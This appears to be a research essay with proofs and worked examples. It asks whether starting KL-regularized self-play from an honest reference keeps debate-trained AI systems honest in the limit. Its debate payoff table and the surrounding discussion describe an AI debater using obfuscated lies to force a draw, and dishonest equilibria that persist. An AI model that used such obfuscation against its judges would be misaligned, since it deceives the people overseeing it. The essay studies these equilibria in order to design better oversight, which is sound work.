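# Whether an honest starting reference biases the limit of repeated reference replacement

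## What is the chain of references, and what would a lasting honesty bias be?

In self-play, copies of one AI system play a game against each other, and training shifts each copy towards the actions that worked well. A policy is a rule that gives every available action a probability. Several self-play methods penalize the learner for moving away from a fixed policy, called the reference policy. Training finds the best policy under that penalty, makes it the new reference, and repeats the process. This produces a chain of references, which in many competitive games ends close to a policy that no opponent can exploit.

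The first reference is usually the uniform policy, which gives all actions the same probability, but a designer could also start from a policy that nearly always reports truthfully. Whether such a start still makes a difference after hundreds of replacements matters in practice, because AI safety researchers have proposed using games to train systems to be honest, and some of these games have honest and dishonest solutions with equal payoffs.

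### Debate as an oversight game

An oversight game is a game that people set up to supervise an AI system whose work they cannot check directly. The best-known example is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows only one line of argument from an enormous tree of possible ones, but if both debaters choose their strongest arguments, that line is evidence about the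 whole tree.

A debater plays honestly in this game if it gives the answer its own computation supports and defends that answer with true statements. This definition concerns only what the debater tells the judge, so it applies whether or not an AI system has intentions. An honest reference is a starting reference that puts most of its probability on strategies in which the debater reports truthfully.

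Debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. A profile, meaning one strategy for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other stays put. The exploitability of a profile is the total amount the players could gain by switching to their best responses, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the claim holds, they hope, both debaters will try to tell the truth in all Nash equilibria. It would then hardly matter which equilibrium training reaches.

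### Equilibria that tie

Zero-sum games often have more than one equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibria form a closed convex set, called the Nash set, as Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) recall in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*. Any blend of two equilibria is therefore also an equilibrium, and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. The equilibria can still differ greatly in behaviour, as Leal (2026) illustrates in *Which Nash Equilibrium?* with Kuhn poker, a miniature poker game. The first player can bluff with the worst card at any rate from zero to one third, as long as the rest of the strategy fits, and loses an average of one eighteenth of a unit per hand in every case.

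Such a tie matters more in an oversight game than in cards, because one of the tied options can be true and the other false. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) describe how this can happen in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A debater can offer an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater has the computing power to find. Under the classic rules, a debater who cannot point to a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use obfuscation to force a draw.

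The table shows the tie for a question whose false answer is more appealing than the true one, so the judge prefers the false answer unless Bob challenges it. The entries are Alice's payoffs, and Bob's are the negatives of these.

| Alice's strategy | Bob challenges | Bob lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0 | 0 |
| Plain lie | −1 | 1 |
| Obfuscated lie | 0 | 1 |

If Bob lets answers pass with some probability w above zero, the obfuscated lie earns Alice w, which is more than honesty earns. Bob can keep Alice's payoff at zero only by challenging every time. Against constant challenges, the plain lie loses, while the honest answer and the obfuscated lie both earn zero. The Nash set therefore consists of all profiles in which Bob always challenges and Alice mixes the honest answer and the obfuscated lie in any proportion. These profiles range from Alice always telling the judge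 the truth to her never doing so, and they all have the same payoffs.

The table is a made-up example, but Kovařík and Carey (2019) proved in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that similar ties occur in a fuller model of debate. In their model, the debaters take turns revealing features of the world to a judge with limited patience, and each debater does better the closer their answer is to the judge's final belief. The optimal answers form an interval. In one example, the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and the judge expects nearly all of them to be 0. Each newly revealed 1 swings the judge from near-certainty in one answer to near-certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last decides the outcome. The interval of optimal answers then runs from 0 to 1. With a random speaking order, the right answer and the worst possible one are equally good strategies.

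Newer protocols leave less room for this. In the one from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to contest. Suppose the claim is true only if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do when at most half really do. Her list of supporting papers then wrongly includes at least a sixth of all the papers, so a random draw from it hits a false entry with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. If the debate is repeated, Alice is unlikely to escape detection. She also may not rest the claim on 50 papers out of 99, because a single error would overturn it, and Bob can win by showing this. Under these rules honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement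 as a black box can work with substantially fewer queries. But the guarantee for honest play covers only questions that break down into sub-claims in this stable way, and ties remain a concern for other questions and other protocols.

When equilibria tie on payoff, something else has to decide which one training reaches. The essay *Unexploitable search* raises a related worry about using honesty as a reward, which is that many solutions may satisfy it and a misaligned system could exploit the freedom to choose among them. The reference policy originally had a different purpose, but it might decide which equilibrium training reaches. In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) asks whether designers can use it to choose an equilibrium deliberately.

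### Why learners have a reference, and why they replace it

References were originally used to stop learners from cycling. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If the first player leans towards heads, the second learns to lean towards tails, the first then does better with tails, and so on. Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that a broad family of learning rules in continuous time behaves similarly in zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action. Almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The "regularized" in their title refers to a term that smooths each player's response to past payoffs, but this term doesn't change the game's payoffs or stop the cycling. The average of play over time does approach an equilibrium, but averaging the successive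 versions of a large neural network is difficult in practice.

A penalty that enters the payoffs themselves works better. The penalty in question uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another distribution q:

KL(p, q) = the sum over actions a of p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).

The KL divergence of p from q is zero only when p equals q. In the debate table, let Alice's reference give 0.90 to the honest answer and 0.05 to each kind of lie. The KL divergence from this reference is log(1/0.90) ≈ 0.11 for the policy that is always honest and log(1/0.05) ≈ 3.00 for the policy that always obfuscates. If q gives an action zero probability and p gives it some, the divergence is infinite. The reference must therefore have full support, meaning it gives every action a positive probability.

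Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, showed that with such a penalty the learners stop cycling and converge, but to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty added rather than that of the original game. One of the games they plot is a lopsided matching pennies, in which the first player receives 1 or 10 for the two kinds of match and −1 for a mismatch. At its equilibrium both players choose the first action with probability 11/13, about 0.85. Under a penalty of weight 10 towards the uniform policy, the probabilities work out at 0.43 for one player and 0.63 for the other.

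One remedy is to weaken the penalty. Leal tried this in Kuhn poker and found that exploitability rose sharply once the weight fell to about 0.2, because the cycling came back. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) made this work in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* by reducing the learning step size along with the penalty weight. The other remedy, from Perolat and colleagues, keeps the penalty weight fixed and changes the reference.

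### Regularized Nash Dynamics

The method that grew out of the 2020 work is called Regularized Nash Dynamics, or R-NaD. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three steps.

1. Change the rewards. Each player pays η log(π(a)/ρ(a)) for playing action a, where π is the player's current policy, ρ is the reference and η is the penalty weight. The opponent receives what the player pays, so the game stays zero-sum. On average over the player's own actions, the payment is η times the KL divergence from the reference.
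2. Learn in the changed game. The learning rule, the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, raises the probability of actions that do better than average and lowers the rest, until the policies come to rest at the one fixed point.
3. Make that fixed point the new reference, and return to the first step.

One pass through the steps is a round. A larger η makes learning within a round faster and more stable but also keeps the result closer to the old reference, so the chain may need more rounds.

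The method became known through Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and which has some 10^535 possible states. DeepNash, the program that Perolat and colleagues built on R-NaD, won 42 of 50 ranked matches on the online platform Gravon in April 2022 and reached third place in its rankings. DeepNash ends each round after a fixed number of learning steps, so its references are only approximate solutions, and it gradually blends each old reward rule into the next. Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, has since taken the record, beating Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws.

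R-NaD is still in use. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) combines it with a learned model of the game, so that much of the training takes place in simulated matches. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where moves are hidden, the system matched the final exploitability of ordinary R-NaD after about a quarter as much real play. In Leduc poker, its default settings did worse than ordinary R-NaD because the learned model got the deal of the cards wrong.

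According to the DeepNash paper's supplement, the first reference can be any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The same passage assumes, for simplicity, that the game has only one equilibrium. The advice is harmless under that assumption, but its consequences are much less clear when the Nash set contains both honest and dishonest members.

### One round as a formula

Let A be the payoff matrix of a game in which the row player, with policy x, wants the payoff to be large and the column player, with policy y, wants it to be small. Write x and y for the current references and x′ and y′ for the policies that solve the round. They solve the penalised game in which the row player maximises, and the column player minimises,

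x′ᵀAy′ − η KL(x′, x) + η KL(y′, y).

Hold y′ fixed and consider the row player's problem. The expected payoff of action a is (Ay′)_a. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must bring no gain, so the quantity

(Ay′)_a − η log(x′(a)/x(a))

has to be the same for all actions. Solving for x′(a), and doing the same for the column player with the sign reversed, gives the round:

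x′(a) ∝ x(a) exp((Ay′)_a / η)

y′(b) ∝ y(b) exp(−(Aᵀx′)_b / η)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policies appear on both sides, so the two equations must hold at once. This matters because with the old y in place of y′, the first line would be the multiplicative-weights rule, whose latest policy failed to converge in Leal's tests on asymmetric matrix games.

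Matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, illustrates the formula. Perolat and colleagues start both players at a probability of 0.999 for heads and set η to 0.2. Solving the two equations numerically gives the following chain.

| Round | First player, heads | Second player, heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.897 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.477 | 0.501 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.505 |

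The first-round values match those Perolat and colleagues report, 0.896 and 0.263, to within about a thousandth. After four rounds, both players have moved from the extreme start to near the equilibrium of one half each. But matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so any chain that converges to an equilibrium must converge to that one.

### What could become of an honest start

The interesting case is a game like the debate table, where Nash equilibria can differ in how much probability they give honest strategies. In such a game, we can run two chains with the same η, one from an honest reference and one from some other reference, until both converge. The honest start has left a lasting bias if the limit of its chain gives honest strategies more probability than the limit of the other chain does. A difference after ten rounds is not enough, since later rounds might undo it. Exploitability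 is zero at both limits, so detecting the bias requires looking at what the policies tell the judge.

Each round uses only the reference just before it, so after enough rounds the starting reference might have no more influence than it had in matching pennies. Both chains would then end at the same mixture of honest answers and obfuscated lies, and the effort put into an honest start would be wasted.

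Alternatively, the chain might converge to the Nash equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the first reference. An honest first reference would then have a predictable and lasting effect, and a designer could work out the limit without running the chain.

Or the starting reference might matter, but the path to the limit might distort its effect. In the debate table, suppose that Bob's first reference accepts half of all answers without a challenge. Until Bob learns to challenge every time, the obfuscated lie gives Alice a higher payoff than honesty does, so each round moves Alice's policy towards obfuscation. Once Bob always challenges, the two strategies have equal payoffs, and Alice has no incentive to move back. The limit could then be less honest than the closest equilibrium, by an amount that depends on how fast Bob learns.

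## Does the chain converge, and what does it keep from its start?

When every round is solved exactly, one inequality prevents the chain from drifting endlessly between equilibria and limits how much honesty it can lose before it settles. Without such a guarantee, a chain in a game with many equilibria could become unexploitable and still move from one equilibrium to another, so that Alice is mostly honest at round 1,000 and mostly dishonest at round 2,000.

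### An inequality that holds for every equilibrium

Let z = (x, y) be the old reference, z′ = (x′, y′) the solution of the round, and z* = (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium of the original game. For profiles, KL(z*, z) means the sum of the two players' divergences, KL(x*, x) + KL(y*, y). Then

KL(z*, z) ≥ KL(z*, z′) + KL(z′, z).

A round therefore never increases the divergence of an equilibrium from the reference, and it reduces that divergence by a large amount when the reference moves far. The proof requires only the formula for one round.

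1. Take logarithms in the row player's formula. This gives log(x′(a)/x(a)) = (Ay′)_a/η − c, where the constant c is the same for all actions.
2. Average both sides over the actions, with the probabilities x*(a) as weights. The left side becomes KL(x*, x) − KL(x*, x′), and the right side becomes x*ᵀAy′/η − c.
3. Average again, now with the weights x′(a). This gives KL(x′, x) = x′ᵀAy′/η − c.
4. Subtract, and c drops out: KL(x*, x) − KL(x*, x′) − KL(x′, x) = (x*ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy′)/η.
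5. The same steps for the column player give KL(y*, y) − KL(y*, y′) − KL(y′, y) = (x′ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy*)/η.
6. Add the two lines. The terms x′ᵀAy′ cancel, which leaves the identity

KL(z*, z) = KL(z*, z′) + KL(z′, z) + (x*ᵀAy′ − x′ᵀAy*)/η.

Let v be the value of the game, which is the row player's payoff in every equilibrium. The strategy x* guarantees the row player at least v against any strategy, and y* limits the row player to at most v. The last term, the shortfall, is therefore never negative, and the inequality follows. The shortfall measures how much the new policies lose against equilibrium opponents.

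In the matching pennies chain from the previous section, the divergence of the equilibrium from the extreme start is 5.52. The first round's move accounts for 4.90 of this, and 0.62 remains. The shortfall is zero because every policy earns zero on average against an opponent who mixes half and half. The remaining divergence falls to 0.03 after the second round and about 0.001 after the third.

Perolat and colleagues prove the inequality for matrix games and extend it to sequential games, where they weight each decision by the equilibrium player's own probability of playing towards it. In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove it for a family of distance measures that includes the KL divergence. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026) point out that the penalty weight may also change from round to round, since the inequality holds for any positive η.

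The proof applies equally to honest and dishonest equilibria. In the debate table, the inequality holds both for the equilibrium in which Alice is always honest and for the one in which she always obfuscates. The chain can move closer to both at once because the starting reference also gives probability to plain lies and unchallenged answers, which no equilibrium uses.

### From the Nash set to a single equilibrium

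Perolat and colleagues use the inequality to prove that the chain converges from a uniform start if every Nash equilibrium is interior, meaning that it uses every action. They conjecture that the result also holds without this condition. The condition matters here because it allows only one equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum matrix game.

To see why, suppose that Bob has an equilibrium strategy that uses all his actions. Each of Alice's equilibrium strategies must then earn exactly v against each of those actions. If Alice had two such strategies, every point on the line through them would have the same property. The line eventually reaches a point where one of her probabilities is zero, and this point is an equilibrium strategy that leaves an action unused. So if all equilibria are interior, there is just one, and the theorem of Perolat and colleagues does not determine what happens in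 a matrix game with ties.

Yu and colleagues require only that at least one equilibrium is interior, which covers some games with ties. One example is a version of matching pennies in which each player also makes a true or false remark that does not affect the payoffs. At equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time, and the remarks can be true in any proportion. Some of these equilibria are interior because they use every combination of coin and remark.

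In their proof, summing the inequality over all rounds shows that the divergences between successive references have a finite sum, so the moves shrink towards zero. The divergence of the interior equilibrium from the reference also stays below its starting value, which keeps every probability away from zero. The references must therefore come close to some full-support profile again and again. Because the moves shrink towards zero, a round that starts at this profile leaves it unchanged, and Yu and colleagues show that any full-support profile with this property is an equilibrium.

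At this point the chain could still drift along the Nash set. The appendix of Perolat and colleagues ends with convergence to the set. Yu and colleagues rule this drift out by applying the inequality once more, with the newly found equilibrium as z*. The divergence of that equilibrium from the reference can never rise and comes arbitrarily close to zero, so it must converge to zero, which means the chain has a single limit.

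### Games in which every equilibrium leaves something unused

The debate table has no interior equilibrium, because in every equilibrium Bob always challenges and Alice never tells a plain lie. Many oversight games are probably like this, since some moves are bad.

Other convergence results come closer but don't fully cover such games. COMAL trains language models by having two policies compete for a human's preference, and its rounds are the same as the KL chain's. Liu and colleagues prove that the chain converges to one equilibrium if some equilibrium uses exactly the actions that the initial policy uses. A full-support start in the debate table fails this condition because no equilibrium there uses every action. A language model that gives every possible reply some probability also fails it, unless some equilibrium uses every possible reply, including gibberish.

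Lu, Zhu and Zhao (2025), in *Divergence-Regularized Discounted Aggregation*, require a full-support start but no interior equilibrium. Their method, DRDA, also handles games with more than two players. For matrix games, they show that if the chain converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. They do not establish when it converges, but in their tests on small matrix games the error fell nearly exponentially. Yu and colleagues also list APMD, a related method by Abe and colleagues, with a guaranteed rate of log T/√T after T steps. That listing does not specify which actions the equilibria must use, so it does not settle the boundary case.

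For two-player zero-sum matrix games, the identity above and a standard fact called strict complementarity are enough to close the gap. Strict complementarity means that every such game has an equilibrium z* that uses all the actions used in any equilibrium, and that each remaining action (a "bad action") does worse against z* by at least some amount δ > 0. The argument assumes that the starting reference has full support, η stays fixed and every round is solved exactly.

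1. The bad actions die out. In each round the shortfall term is at least δ/η times the total probability of bad actions in the new reference. All the shortfall terms together cannot exceed KL(z*, z₀), where z₀ is the starting reference. The probability of bad actions, added up over all rounds, is therefore at most η KL(z*, z₀)/δ. Since this is finite, the probability goes to zero.
2. The other actions survive. If one of them lost all its probability, the divergence of z* from the reference would grow without limit, and the inequality forbids that.
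3. Take any profile z° that the references approach again and again. It uses exactly the actions that survive. Late moves are tiny, so the round formula forces these actions to have nearly equal payoffs, and at z° they all earn v.
4. The chain converges to z°. The identity holds for any profile in place of z*, because only the sign of the shortfall depends on equilibrium. With z° in that place, the shortfall can be negative only because of the bad actions. By step 1 their remaining total shrinks to zero, so the divergence of z° from the reference can rise only by amounts that vanish. It also comes arbitrarily close to zero, and so it converges to zero.
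5. The limit is an equilibrium. If a bad action did better than v against z°, its probability relative to the surviving actions would grow by at least a constant factor in every late round. This contradicts step 1.

In the debate table, suppose Alice starts with probability 0.90 on the honest answer and 0.05 on each kind of lie, and Bob challenges half the time. If z* is the equilibrium in which Alice mixes honesty and obfuscation equally, then KL(z*, z₀) is 1.55 and δ is 0.5. With η = 1, the probabilities of a plain lie and of an unchallenged answer, summed over the infinite chain, total at most 3.1. Only Bob's mistakes reward obfuscation, so this bound also limits how far they can push Alice toward it.

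The argument does not prove the full conjecture of Perolat and colleagues, which also concerns sequential games with a separate penalty at each decision. The argument covers a sequential game only if the policy is a distribution over complete plans and the penalty applies to that distribution. Rounds that stop early also need separate treatment.

Practical algorithms usually depart from the theory in several of these ways at once. NashPG, the neural-network method of Yu and colleagues, has no formal guarantee because it penalises each decision separately, cuts rounds short and is applied to games in which every equilibrium may leave some actions unused. It still showed no sign of divergence in seven games, from Kuhn poker to no-limit Texas Hold'em, once the penalty weight was large enough. However, the main measure was exploitability, which would be just as low for a policy drifting along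 the Nash set as for one that had settled.

### A learner that reaches the Nash set and never settles

Drifting of this kind occurs in fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules for games. Each player counts how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the frequencies converge to the set of Nash equilibria. They need not converge to a single point, which is the subject of *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026).

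Ties alone can prevent convergence. Suppose a player has two actions that always earn zero. Moon gives a fixed rule for choosing between them that makes the second action's frequency exactly 1/2 after 2, 4, 8, 16, ... steps and exactly 2/3 after 3, 6, 12, 24, ... steps. Random choices would have made the frequency converge to 1/2, so the failure in this game comes from the tie-breaking rule.

Moon's main theorem identifies games in which no way of breaking ties helps. A simple game of the relevant kind has these payoffs for the first player:

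| First player | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The second player can limit the first player's payoff to 1/4 by playing column 3. The first player can guarantee 1/4 by choosing action 1 with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. If action 1 is a truthful report and action 2 a false one, the first player's equilibrium strategies range from reporting truthfully 25% of the time to 75% of the time.

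The theorem applies when, after strictly dominated actions are removed, one player's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size and each uses every remaining action. That player's frequencies never converge to a single equilibrium if they start outside the region or if the player starts with no history. Inside the region, the player's past choices carry the frequencies out of it. At the edge, the opponent occasionally departs from its only equilibrium action. These departures never give all of the first player's actions the same payoff, so the accumulated payoffs become unbalanced and some actions stop being best responses.

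The KL chain does settle in the same game. In one example, the first player starts with probability 0.90 on action 1, the second starts from the uniform policy, and η is 0.1. Solving the round equations numerically gives probabilities of 0.611, 0.541, 0.533 and 0.532 for action 1 after rounds one to four, and later rounds do not change the third decimal.

The KL chain converges because the divergence between it and any equilibrium never increases. Small steps do not explain the difference from fictitious play, whose steps also shrink as its history grows. Fictitious play may not converge, in which case it has no limit that could depend on its starting point.

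### How much honesty the limit must keep

Since the inequality holds in every round, it also holds between the start and the limit: KL(z*, limit) ≤ KL(z*, start) for every equilibrium z*. The implications for honesty depend on the game's equilibria.

**A reference that is already an equilibrium never changes.** The old reference can then serve as z*, which makes the left side of the inequality zero, so the new reference must equal the old one. In matching pennies with remarks, suppose both players start with probability 0.45 on each side of the coin with a true remark and 0.05 on each side with a false one. This is an equilibrium with full support, so the share of true remarks stays at 90%. A start with 10% true remarks, arranged in the same way, would also stay fixed.

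**If honest play is a pure equilibrium, the starting reference sets a minimum probability of honest play.** In a pure equilibrium, each player always chooses one action. Suppose these are the honest actions, and the reference gives them probabilities p and q. The divergence of the equilibrium from the reference is then −log p − log q = −log(pq). This divergence never rises as the reference is replaced, so pq never falls. If p and q both start at 0.9, pq stays at 0.81 or more. Since neither probability can exceed 1, each must also stay at 0.81 or more.

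The floor is higher in a symmetric game where both players start with the same policy. Their policies then stay equal in every round, so the product is p² and p never falls below 0.9. COMAL's preference game meets both conditions. If any honest reply wins at least half the time against every other reply, its probability never falls in the exact chain.

In the debate table, which is not symmetric, the lower bound on Alice's final probability of honesty depends on how often Bob challenges at the start. Honest answers and constant challenges form a pure equilibrium. If Alice starts at 0.90 honest and Bob challenges with probability 0.50, the product is 0.45. Bob's probability of challenging converges to 1, so the bound guarantees only that Alice's probability of honesty ends at 0.45 or higher. If Bob starts at 0.99, her lower bound is 0.891. Starting with a reliable challenger therefore protects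 Alice's honesty, even though Bob learns to challenge every time in either case.

The obfuscated lie together with constant challenges is also a pure equilibrium, so dishonesty also has a floor. The table compares the honest start with an obfuscating start, where Alice plays the obfuscated lie with probability 0.90 and each of her other strategies with probability 0.05.

| Alice's start | Bob's first probability of challenging | Range for Alice's honesty in the limit |
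|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.450 to 0.975 |
| Obfuscating | 0.50 | 0.025 to 0.550 |
| Honest | 0.99 | 0.891 to 0.951 |
| Obfuscating | 0.99 | 0.050 to 0.109 |

With Bob at 0.50, the ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the floors alone which chain ends more honest. The ranges are far apart with Bob at 0.99, so the honest start leaves a lasting bias regardless of the penalty weight or the number of rounds.

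**The limit keeps both honest and dishonest equilibrium play.** From a full-support start, the limit gives positive probability to every action that some equilibrium uses. Otherwise the divergence of that equilibrium from the reference would become infinite. In the debate table, Alice therefore keeps a positive probability of both honesty and obfuscation, however extreme the start, and only the plain lie disappears.

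The sequential version of the inequality leads to the same conclusion for Kuhn poker, where the first player bluffs with the worst card in some equilibria but not in others. A chain of exact rounds with full support at the start cannot converge to an equilibrium in which the first player never bluffs with that card. A more honest starting reference can only make a dishonest action rarer, so designers who want the action to vanish completely need to change the game so that no equilibrium uses it.

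**A chain that starts near the Nash set ends near the equilibrium closest to its start.** Let ẑ be that equilibrium and let ε be KL(ẑ, start). Then KL(ẑ, limit) is at most ε. By Pinsker's inequality, KL(p, q) is at least half the square of the sum of |p(a) − q(a)| over all actions a. The probability of any set of actions differs between p and q by at most half that sum. So for each player, the probability of honest actions in the limit is within √(ε/2) of its value at ẑ.

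For ε = 0.02, the margin is 0.10. In the debate table, the equilibrium closest to the honest start gives plain lies zero probability and rescales the other two probabilities, which makes Alice 94.7% honest. Its divergence is −log(0.95c), where c is Bob's first probability of challenging. With c = 0.99 the margin is 0.18, and with c = 0.50 it is 0.61, which guarantees very little. The bound for pure equilibria is stronger in both cases, but the Pinsker bound also works when every honest equilibrium is mixed.

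### Why a purely honest reference is different

All the guarantees for full-support starts fail if the reference gives some actions zero probability. The round formula multiplies an action's old probability by a positive factor, so an action that starts at zero stays at zero, however well it would do.

If the reference has Alice honest with probability 1, she stays honest forever. Suppose Bob starts by challenging half the time. Both of his options have the same payoff against an honest Alice, so his policy doesn't change either, and the chain never moves from its starting point. This profile is not an equilibrium, because Alice would get 0.5 from an obfuscated lie and gets 0 from honesty. The exploitability stays at 0.5 in every round.

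Liu and colleagues build this restriction into their game, which admits only policies within the support of the initial one. Their equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any such policy. The guarantee does not cover replies that have zero probability under the initial policy, and an outside adversary may well use them.

Unlike a probability of zero, a tiny starting probability can grow. Suppose Alice starts with a one-in-a-million probability of the obfuscated lie and Bob again challenges half the time. Each round with η = 1 then multiplies the lie's odds relative to honesty by about e^0.5, or 1.65, and Bob has almost no reason to change while lies are this rare. After 14 rounds the obfuscated lie is about a thousand times as likely as at the start, and it is still growing.

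## When does the chain end at the equilibrium closest to the honest start?

The inequality in the previous section leaves a range of possible limits. That range narrows to a single point, the equilibrium closest to the chain's start, when a single learner has fixed rewards or when the opponent in a game has an equilibrium strategy that uses all of the opponent's actions. In both cases, a designer can calculate the final share of honest play before training begins.

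### One learner with fixed rewards

Suppose Bob never changes his policy, so that each of Alice's actions a has a fixed reward r(a). One round then gives

x′(a) ∝ x(a) exp(r(a)/η).

The same product of a reference and a payoff factor appears in *Blending Data-Driven Priors in Dynamic Games* (2024), where the reference is a policy learned from data on human interactions. Every further round multiplies by the same factor, so after K rounds

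x_K(a) ∝ x₀(a) exp(K r(a)/η),

where x₀ is the starting reference. If one action earns g less than another, its odds against the better action shrink by the factor exp(−g/η) in each round and go to zero. If two actions both earn the highest reward, their odds never move. The limit is therefore the starting policy restricted to the best actions and rescaled to add up to one. Whatever share honest actions had among the best actions at the start, they have exactly that share at the end.

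If Bob challenges every time in the debate table, only the plain lie loses. Alice again starts at 0.90 on honesty and 0.05 on each kind of lie. With η = 1, the plain lie falls to about 0.3% after three rounds. The odds of honesty against obfuscation stay at 18 to 1, so Alice ends 94.7% honest.

No other optimal policy is closer to the start. Let B be the set of best actions and x₀(B) their total starting probability. For any policy p that uses only actions in B,

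KL(p, x₀) = KL(p, limit) + log(1/x₀(B)).

The last term is the same for every such p, and the term before it is zero only when p is the limit.

The formula also shows that K rounds with penalty weight η give the same result as one round from x₀ with weight η/K. For a single learner, repeatedly replacing the reference has the same effect as keeping the first reference and weakening the penalty.

Researchers in optimisation knew this long before R-NaD. Linear programming means minimising a linear cost over non-negative numbers that satisfy linear equations. Alice's problem is a small case, with a single equation requiring her probabilities to add up to one. If the first reference stays in place while the penalty weight falls towards zero, the solutions trace a curve called the central path. *Central paths, generalized proximal point methods, and Cauchy trajectories in Riemannian manifolds*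 (Iusem et al., 1999) proved that in linear programming the chain of replaced references lies on this curve. *Dual convergence of the proximal point method with Bregman distances* (Cruz Neto, Ferreira and colleagues, 2007) restates the result for weights that change from round to round. Rounds with weights η₁, …, η_K end where a single round with weight 1/(1/η₁ + … + 1/η_K) would end, and the limit is the optimal solution closest to the start.

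### Actions with identical payoffs

When Bob learns too, Alice's rewards change in every round and the formula for K rounds no longer applies. One part of it survives in any game. Dividing the round formula for action a by the one for action b gives

x′(a)/x′(b) = (x(a)/x(b)) · exp(((Ay′)_a − (Ay′)_b)/η).

If a and b earn Alice the same payoff against each of Bob's actions, the exponent is zero, so the odds between them keep their starting value in every round. This holds even if the chain doesn't converge. It also holds in games that aren't zero-sum or that have several opponents, because only Alice's own payoffs enter the formula.

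An honest start therefore lasts wherever the truth of a statement has no effect at all on the speaker's payoff, as in matching pennies with remarks. Even there, it is the odds between identical actions that last, and the overall share of true remarks can still change. Suppose a player starts with these probabilities:

| | True remark | False remark |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tails | 0.1 | 0.2 |

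The player is truthful 70% of the time, mostly because heads is common and usually comes with a true remark. In the limit, the player shows heads half the time. The odds that a remark is true are still 6 to 1 with heads and 1 to 2 with tails, so the share of true remarks is ½ · 6/7 + ½ · 1/3, or 59.5%.

In most oversight games, honest and dishonest actions are not duplicates. In the debate table, for example, the honest answer and the obfuscated lie have the same payoff only against a challenge.

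### When both players learn

Write y₁, …, y_K for Bob's policies after each round. Taking logarithms in Alice's round formula and adding up K rounds gives

log(x_K(a)/x₀(a)) = (Ay₁ + … + Ay_K)_a/η − C,

where C is the same for all actions. A single round from x₀ with weight η/K would have K(Ay)_a/η in place of the sum, with y being Bob's policy in that one round. The chain responds to Bob's whole history, including early policies that are far from any equilibrium. With two learners, replacing the reference is therefore no longer the same as weakening the penalty around the first one.

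Weakening the penalty does lead to the closest equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game. Let z₀ be the starting profile, with full support, and let z′ solve one round from z₀. The inequality gives KL(z′, z₀) ≤ KL(z*, z₀) for every equilibrium z*, so z′ is never farther from the start than the closest equilibrium. As the penalty weight goes to zero, so does the exploitability of z′. The solutions must therefore approach the closest equilibrium, because it is the only one within that distance.

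When the reference is replaced each round, the same conclusion requires a condition on the opponent, Bob. Suppose he has an equilibrium strategy y° that uses all his actions. As before, the start has full support, η is fixed and every round is exact.

1. As the previous section noted, any equilibrium strategy x* of Alice's then earns exactly the game's value v against every action Bob has. If it earned more against one of them, it would also earn more than v against y°.
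2. Average the formula for K rounds over Alice's actions, with the probabilities x*(a) as weights. The left side becomes KL(x*, x₀) − KL(x*, x_K). On the right, each term x*ᵀAy_k equals v, so the right side is Kv/η − C. This number does not depend on which equilibrium strategy x* is.
3. Let K grow. The chain converges, and Alice's limit x∞ is an equilibrium strategy that gives positive probability to every action any of her equilibrium strategies uses. The difference KL(x*, x₀) − KL(x*, x∞) is therefore also the same for every x*. Setting x* = x∞ shows that it equals KL(x∞, x₀), so

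KL(x*, x₀) = KL(x*, x∞) + KL(x∞, x₀).

4. The term KL(x*, x∞) is zero only when x* = x∞. Alice's limit is therefore her closest equilibrium strategy.

Perolat and colleagues use the indifference in step 1 for games with an interior equilibrium, where it holds for both players. Here only Bob needs a full-support equilibrium strategy, and Alice may have bad actions that no equilibrium uses. If both players have full-support equilibrium strategies, the whole limit profile is the equilibrium closest to the honest start, because a profile's divergence is the sum of the players' divergences.

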